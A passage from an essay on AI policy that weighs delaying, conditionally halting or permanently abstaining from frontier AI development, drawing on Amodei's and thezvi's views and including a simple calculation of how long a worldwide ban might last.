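In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports delaying AI at most. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great and he believes it can be made safe. thezvi objects that this leaves open the crucial question of whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Someone who would want one should be working on how to get the others to join, while what China does is irrelevant to someone who would not want a pause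 even then.

**Delay** needs the fewest participants. A few companies can arrange a delay of weeks, but a delay of years would need laws covering every leading developer, and either similar restraint from China or an American lead large enough that China wouldn't catch up in the meantime. A delay is compatible with Sutton's forecast because he gave no date.

A conditional halt, like the one in the October 2025 statement, would have to cover every country able to train such a system. It would need inspections, control over chips, and probably limits on some research. Someone would also have to decide when the condition had been met, and the statement doesn't specify who. That decision should not rest with people who would make a fortune by declaring the problem solved. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be made safe, but thezvi complains that he doesn't explain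 how the company would find this out.

**Permanent abstention** requires all of this indefinitely. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. It has about an 88 percent chance of lasting 13 years, roughly until 2040, but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to stay below 0.07 percent. The risk would rise as computing becomes cheaper, and fall with better inspections or a moral consensus as strong as the one against human cloning. A national law like the one Casar and Sanders propose could not create a worldwide ban alone, and a later Congress could repeal it.
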